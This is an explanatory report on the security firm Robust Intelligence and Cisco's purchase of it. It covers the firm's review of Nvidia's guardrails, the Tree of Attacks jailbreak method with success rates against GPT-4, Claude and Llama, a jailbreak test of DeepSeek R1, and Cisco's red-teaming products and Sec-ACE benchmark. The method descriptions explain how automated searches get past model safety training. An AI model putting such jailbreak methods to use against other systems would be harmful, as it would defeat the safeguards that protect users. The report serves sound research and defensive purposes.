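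Nvidia had already warned that its examples were meant as demonstrations, "not as out-of-the-box safety features," and that developers should strengthen them before using them in a real product. The reviewers quoted and agreed with this warning. After the Financial Times asked for comment, Nvidia told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the root causes, and the reviewers wrote that Nvidia planned to address the other issues in later versions. Jonathan Cohen, Nvidia's vice-president of applied research, called the software a starting point and said that Nvidia had received no other reports of it misbehaving. Robust Intelligence advised its clients to avoid the product.

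The review was a set of demonstrations. The reviewers judged the conversations themselves and didn't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't use the review to compare NeMo Guardrails with other products. It is also badly out of date. Nvidia has since built a set of guardrail services for businesses around the software, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the software as part of Red Hat's AI platform.

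The most useful part of the review was probably its design advice. The reviewers argued that a company should keep private data away from a chatbot altogether, because a determined user can disguise a request for it in endless ways. They wrote that guardrails and firewalls are "no substitute for appropriate security design", which applied to their own employer's firewall as much as to Nvidia's software.

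### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

The company's best-known research is Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a jailbreaking method that it developed with Yale University and later built into its own testing engine. The method uses language models to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on another model. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) compared it with PAIR, the best earlier method that also worked without access to a model's inner workings.

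The researchers' main test set had 50 harmful requests. To judge success, they had GPT-4 score the answers and also scored them by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one. The table shows the share of requests for which each method succeeded.

| Target model | Tree of Attacks, judged by GPT-4 | PAIR, judged by GPT-4 | Tree of Attacks, judged by hand | PAIR, judged by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
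| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Against GPT-4, the new method needed an average of 28.8 queries per request, while PAIR needed 39.6. The paper's introduction gives 37.7 for PAIR, but the detailed results list that figure for GPT-3.5. The 90% success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, not the share of prompts that worked.

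The results depend heavily on the judge. When people scored the answers instead of GPT-4, the new method's lead on GPT-4 fell from 15 requests to 7, probably because GPT-4 also guided the search, which stopped as soon as GPT-4 rated an answer a success. As in Singer's Google Maps example, a search for answers that GPT-4 scores highly will tend to find some that it scores too highly. A bad judge can also make an attack look weak. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the guide, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because the weaker model kept ending the search early by rating failed attempts as successes.

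Tree of Attacks was almost certainly better than PAIR. A lead of 7 requests out of 50 could be luck, but it also came out ahead on all nine models in the study when the results were graded by hand. On a second set of 123 requests, it succeeded against GPT-4 89% of the time, compared with 60% for PAIR, with GPT-4 judging the results. Those requests were variants of the first 50, so they don't show how the method would do on very different ones. Mehrotra and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences.

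Some of the company's claims about the method were too broad. Robust Intelligence's *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023) said that the weakness was universal and that more capable models were easier to break. The company also advertised a jailbreak of "GPT-4 and Llama-2 in 60 seconds" on its home page. But the method succeeded on only 2 of 50 requests (4%) to Llama-2-7B, and Claude 3 Opus, a far more capable model that the researchers added later, was harder to break than GPT-4. The low rate for Llama-2-7B partly reflects a limit of this attack, since an older method that needs access to a model's inner workings succeeded on 54% of the same requests.

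All these models are now several generations old, so the percentages don't show how safe a model is in late 2026. They are still good evidence that safety training alone didn't stop repeated automated attacks in 2023 and 2024.

### Publishing flaws and selling protection

Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in showing that AI models were unsafe. The second part of the Nvidia review and the announcement of Tree of Attacks both end with an invitation to learn about the company's AI firewall. Cisco still lists the studies on jailbreaking, data extraction and fine-tuning on the same page as its security product.

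This doesn't make the results wrong. Most include enough detail for an outsider to check them and see that some of the slogans go too far. Publication also led the dataset maintainers to add checks and Nvidia to fix a fault. Attackers can read the papers too, but Mehrotra and colleagues point out that developers can use automated attacks to create examples for safety training.

The bigger problem is that the company published tests of other companies' guardrails but not of its own firewall. It had much more reason to publish a competitor's failure than its own. Mehrotra and colleagues tested one filter, Meta's Llama Guard, and found that it made little difference. Their method succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 with the filter and 90% without it. The company could have run the same test on its own firewall, with the same 50 requests, but neither the paper nor the announcement includes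 that result, and the Nvidia review has no equivalent test. Robust Intelligence may have run such tests privately. Customers could learn a good deal from the published research about why a model might need a firewall, but almost nothing about whether this one worked.

### Shared standards

The company's work on standards is less open to this objection, because other organisations had a say in the result. The most substantial example is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Anderson and Alie Fordyce of Robust Intelligence wrote the first edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), with one co-author from NIST and one from Northeastern University.

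The taxonomy gives security teams a common vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge of the model, and describes defences and their limits. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Adversarial Machine Learning; NIST Publishes Work Laying Out Types of Threats*, the first edition made clear that existing defences offered no robust assurance of full protection. Two Robust Intelligence employees co-wrote that edition, although the company sold such defences.

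*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) updated the taxonomy in March 2025. Anderson and Fordyce again contributed, this time for Cisco, and one new author joined from each of the British and American government institutes for AI safety and security. For predictive models, the new edition covers poisoning, attempts to fool a model in use, and attacks on privacy. According to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, the part on generative AI includes prompt injection, attacks through other people's models and data, and the security of AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

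The company also says it developed the AI Risk Database with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The database was meant to help developers judge the risks of models they download from other people, such as the hidden code that AI Validation scanned files for. In its description of the project, the company doesn't say how many developers used the database.

Robust Intelligence also says it contributed to the OWASP list, but does not say which parts it wrote. Many volunteers worked on the list, so the claim is modest. It still had some commercial value, because the company could then sell tests it had matched to a list it had helped write.

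## What did Cisco buy, and what has it done with it?

Cisco announced the deal on 26 August 2024, according to its list of acquisitions. On 24 September, Cisco (2024) added a note to the announcement saying that it had completed the purchase. A later Cisco product page gives October, but the note is better evidence because Cisco wrote it at the time.

### The price

Cisco did not disclose what it paid. Warner gives the price as $400 million. That is about nine times the $44 million in funding that Robust Intelligence had announced, and up to twice the valuation that Calcalist reported for the last round. Warner was writing for one of Robust Intelligence's investors, which had an interest in the sale looking like a success.

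Cisco's financial reports suggest a lower price, at least for the shares. Cisco (2024) lists only two completed acquisitions in its results for the quarter to 26 October 2024, Robust Intelligence and the cloud application security company DeepFactor. Its regulatory filing for the same quarter puts the total paid for acquisitions at $225 million, mostly in cash, so Robust Intelligence can't have cost more than that and probably cost somewhat less. Any later correction was too small to explain the gap, since Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the following quarter gives a total of only $259 million for all acquisitions over six months.

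Both figures could still be right. Buyers often promise extra pay to employees who stay after a sale, and Cisco records this pay as an expense, separately from the purchase price. In October 2024, Cisco expected to owe up to $1.3 billion in such pay across all its acquisitions, including the much larger purchase of the data company Splunk. If Cisco's whole offer for Robust Intelligence was worth $400 million, well over $100 million of that was probably pay for employees who stayed.

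Investors in the last round may have nearly doubled their money if shareholders received $400 million, but they roughly broke even if shareholders received $225 million or less.

In the filing, Cisco valued the combined technology of Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor at $93 million and their customer relationships at $12 million, and expected both to stay useful for about four years. It recorded another $134 million as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to any particular asset. Although the figures cover both companies, they suggest that Cisco cared much more about the software and its potential uses than about Robust Intelligence's existing customers.

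### Why they made the deal

Singer told Warner that language models were growing faster than his company could, and that he needed a larger partner to have the effect he wanted. "Cisco runs the internet," he said, and he imagined a Robust Intelligence firewall protecting every AI application on it.

Cisco's reason was similar. It planned to put the start-up's filters inside the security and networking products that its customers' data already passed through. As a start-up, Robust Intelligence could protect only the applications a customer chose to connect to its firewall. A company's network also carries traffic from applications its security team doesn't know about, such as a chatbot that one department signed up for on its own. Cisco said the combination would give it "unparalleled visibility into all of a customer's AI traffic".

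"All" is too strong, because most internet traffic is encrypted and a network product has to decrypt a prompt before it can check it. It also can't inspect a prompt that an employee sends from a personal phone over a mobile network. The visibility it does have reduces employees' privacy, because a product that can find a leaked password in a prompt can also read the rest of the prompt.

Cisco also needed growth in security. Its revenue from security products doubled to about $2 billion in the quarter when the deal closed, but without Splunk it grew by 2%. Robust Intelligence was far too small to change this by itself. Cisco left the revenue of both new companies out of its filing because the effect was not material.

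Calcalist traces the purchase to a $1 billion fund for AI companies that Cisco announced in June 2024. The fund can't be the whole explanation, since Cisco first invested in Robust Intelligence a couple of years earlier.

### Cisco AI Defense

Cisco launched AI Defense, its commercial product for testing and protecting AI applications, in January 2025. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, describe four parts:

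- finding the AI models and applications that a company is using
- scanning models and other components that come from outside
- attacking the company's own AI applications to find weaknesses
- filtering what goes into and out of them while they run

They say AI Defense was the first product for businesses to combine all four. On its product page, Cisco calls Robust Intelligence "foundational" to AI Defense and credits it with pioneering algorithmic red teaming and the AI firewall, but doesn't specify which parts of the product came from it. The last two parts closely match the start-up's AI Validation and AI Protection. The start-up had also scanned model files for hidden code. Cisco's network products help most with finding applications that nobody has registered.

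Cisco's ownership made it possible to do more with the scanning. In April 2025, Cisco (2025) announced controls that would block a dangerous model file before it entered the customer's network, instead of only warning about it. The controls would also block files with risky software licences and flag models from suppliers the customer had prohibited.

AI Defense has two kinds of red teaming. The standard kind runs a broad set of attacks that could work on almost any application, such as jailbreaks and attempts to extract private data. For the adaptive kind, the customer describes its concern in plain language. A bank might want to know whether its assistant will promise a customer a loan that the bank hasn't approved. The software examines the application, tries attacks aimed at that failure, and uses the answers to improve the next attempt. The customer can then build a guardrail against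 whatever the software finds.

In March 2026 Cisco introduced an Explorer Edition of AI Defense, which companies could use to red-team their own models (Techzine, *Cisco puts AI agents on a leash and AI models to the test*, 2026). DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software group, told Cisco's news site that customers could start with this edition, and that the full version would then connect them to Secure Access, the Cisco product that controls what employees can reach online. This is convenient for companies that already use Secure Access, but those that use a competitor's product have reason to wonder how well AI Defense will work without Secure Access.

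AI Defense had about 400 to 500 customers by November 2026, according to *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (Narcisi, 2026). That is an increase from the "dozens" that Robust Intelligence reported in 2021, if both companies counted customers the same way. But the number apparently comes from Cisco, and Narcisi doesn't report how many of these customers pay or how much of the product they use. Warner names one customer, the carmaker BMW, which wanted help securing a concept car with AI features. Customer numbers are also weak evidence of how many attacks the product stops. The best outside evidence of that is still ML6's test on Dutch prompts.

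### Foundation AI and the people

In April 2025 Cisco launched Foundation AI, a research group of AI and security experts who had joined through the purchase of Robust Intelligence. The group mostly builds AI that helps security staff protect other systems, for example by sorting through alerts or explaining a newly discovered flaw, whereas Robust Intelligence had protected AI systems themselves from attack.

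Its first model, Foundation-sec-8B, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the group trained further on cybersecurity text and that anyone can download. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes it small enough for a company to run on its own machines without sending confidential security records to an outside supplier. The group reported that it matched Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times as large, on some security tasks. The team had warned about this kind of model in its earlier research on fine-tuning.

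Cisco's announcement described the April release as the first open-source reasoning model built for security, meaning a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. That description seems to have been premature, because the April model was not a reasoning model. SiliconANGLE (2026) did not report the launch of Foundation-sec-8B-Reasoning until January 2026.

Most of the start-up's leading figures stayed at first. Singer, then a Cisco vice-president, introduced Foundation AI, and he, Oshiba, Anderson and Amin Karbasi all helped to write the technical report on its first model. Karbasi, who had helped to develop Tree of Attacks with Pruning, was still publishing for Cisco in December 2026. It is less clear what the other three were doing by then. Sampath, who spoke for AI Defense that autumn, had joined Cisco when it bought another start-up, the email security company Armorblox.

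### The test of DeepSeek R1

The team's best-known work in its first months at Cisco was a safety test of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model drew wide attention because it seemed to rival American models at a much lower training cost. Within two weeks of the release, Karbasi and his colleague Paul Kassianik published results on Cisco's blog from the test, which was done with the University of Pennsylvania.

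The researchers picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each. They reported that the whole test cost less than $50. The table shows how often the program got a harmful answer.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
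| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| o1-preview | 26% |

Fifty requests are enough to show that R1 had very little resistance to this attack. If it could resist even 6% of such requests, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 50. The sample is also large enough to show that R1 was less resistant than OpenAI's o1-preview, the other reasoning model in the test, but not that it was less resistant than Meta's Llama 3.1, which resisted just two requests. The headline figure of 100% was accurate, but a reader who saw only that figure could easily have thought R1 was uniquely unsafe.

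The researchers suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have weakened its safety. The test can't show this, because the models differed in many other ways and Llama, which was trained without those methods, did almost as badly. The researchers also didn't name the jailbreaking program they used, which makes their test harder for outsiders to repeat than the Tree of Attacks study. They recommended third-party guardrails, which Cisco had started selling that same month.

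### Sec-ACE

Foundation AI released a much larger piece of research on 2 December 2026. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,294 tasks that measures how well AI agents do security work. Each agent gets a goal, some tools and an isolated workspace, and works until it submits an answer, gives up or runs out of resources.

The tasks fall into four groups. The largest is capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent must break a program or a code to find a hidden piece of text (the flag). The other three involve breaking into running systems, investigating signs of an intrusion, and repairing real flaws in widely used software. The table gives the best score in each group among 28 models as of 10 November, taken from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026).

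| Group | Tasks | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 850 | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Breaking into live systems | 229 | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating intrusions | 37 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repairing flaws | 178 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

On the capture-the-flag puzzles, the cost per call ranged from $0.06 to $3.84 and had no direct link to performance.

Ten of the 28 models have no scores for attacking, eight of them because the model's provider refused such tasks or didn't serve them. These ten models hold seven of the eight best scores for investigating intrusions. One likely explanation is that providers put the tightest restrictions on their most capable models, in which case a missing score is no evidence of whether a model could carry out an attack. The winner in the first two groups was the best only of the models that were scored.

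The grading is more reliable for some groups than for others. Flag-finding is easy to grade because an agent either finds the flag or doesn't. For repairs, another language model reads the agent's changes and decides whether they fix the flaw. This is a risk, since the team's own results for Tree of Attacks changed a good deal depending on the judge. As useful checks, Sec-ACE also reports whether a known attack still works on the repaired software and whether the software passes its own tests. The ranking for investigations needs the most caution, because its 325 questions cover only 37 scenarios, and an agent that misreads one scenario will probably get several questions wrong.

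Some of the tasks come from public competitions and published security advisories, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. Cisco has made the tasks and code public, which lets other people check for this and rerun the tests. Publishing them also makes it easier for the answers to end up in the training data of future models.

### Claude Mythos

On 9 November 2026 Cisco announced that AI Defense would use Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, for adaptive red teaming. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because of what attackers could do with it. In AI Defense, Mythos will help work out how a target might fail and then write the attacks.

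Cisco describes three controls. The software may attack only targets that the customer has permission to test, each test must be in a particular person's name, and the system keeps full records for later review. Customers choose the target and the goal but can't send their own instructions to Mythos directly. Sampath told Narcisi that Cisco also runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where Cisco controls what Mythos can reach. These limits are sensible, but the first depends on how well Cisco checks that a customer has permission, and the announcement doesn't explain how that check works.

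Most customers couldn't use any of this when Cisco announced it. Narcisi reports that the feature was "coming soon for select enterprises", and that Cisco planned to extend it to more qualified customers but had set no date. Sampath, however, sounded as though it was already available when he said, "We give access to Mythos via Cisco AI Defense".

A stronger model will probably find more weaknesses, as Tree of Attacks did when it used GPT-4 to guide its attacks instead of a weaker model. Sampath called the addition of Mythos "a game changer" for the firms that resell Cisco's products, but he gave no figures for how many more weaknesses it finds than the previous version.

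### Reach and independence

The sale gave Robust Intelligence's technology far more ways to reach customers than a start-up with a few dozen clients could have built in two years. Cisco can add the technology to equipment that companies already own, and Sampath wants resellers to use it for every client that is introducing AI agents.

Robust Intelligence was never a neutral tester, since it sold products to fix the problems it found. But it had fewer business partners to offend than Cisco does. In 2023 it told its clients to avoid Nvidia's guardrail software. Cisco now sells equipment for AI data centres together with Nvidia, and an Nvidia research manager supplied a favourable quotation for the launch of Sec-ACE. Cisco seems unlikely to publish the same advice today. The DeepSeek test is some evidence against this, because it included unflattering results for OpenAI, Google and Meta, although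 the target in the headline was a Chinese company.

Cisco has since moved closer to the companies whose models it ranks. On 23 November 2026, nine days before Sec-ACE's release, Cisco (2026) announced Shirudo, a joint project with OpenAI to make computer infrastructure better at defending itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber leads two of the four groups in Sec-ACE, and models from Anthropic, the supplier of Mythos, lead the other two. Ashish Goel, a Stanford professor whom Yang and Karbasi quote in support of the benchmark, says such tests should be "maintained independently of model developers" and considers Cisco well placed to do it. Cisco doesn't develop competing models, which supports his view, but it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, so it isn't fully independent of them. There is no sign that these ties affected the scores. Anyone who doubts the scores can rerun the tasks, whereas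 Cisco's customers can't rerun the private tests behind AI Defense.
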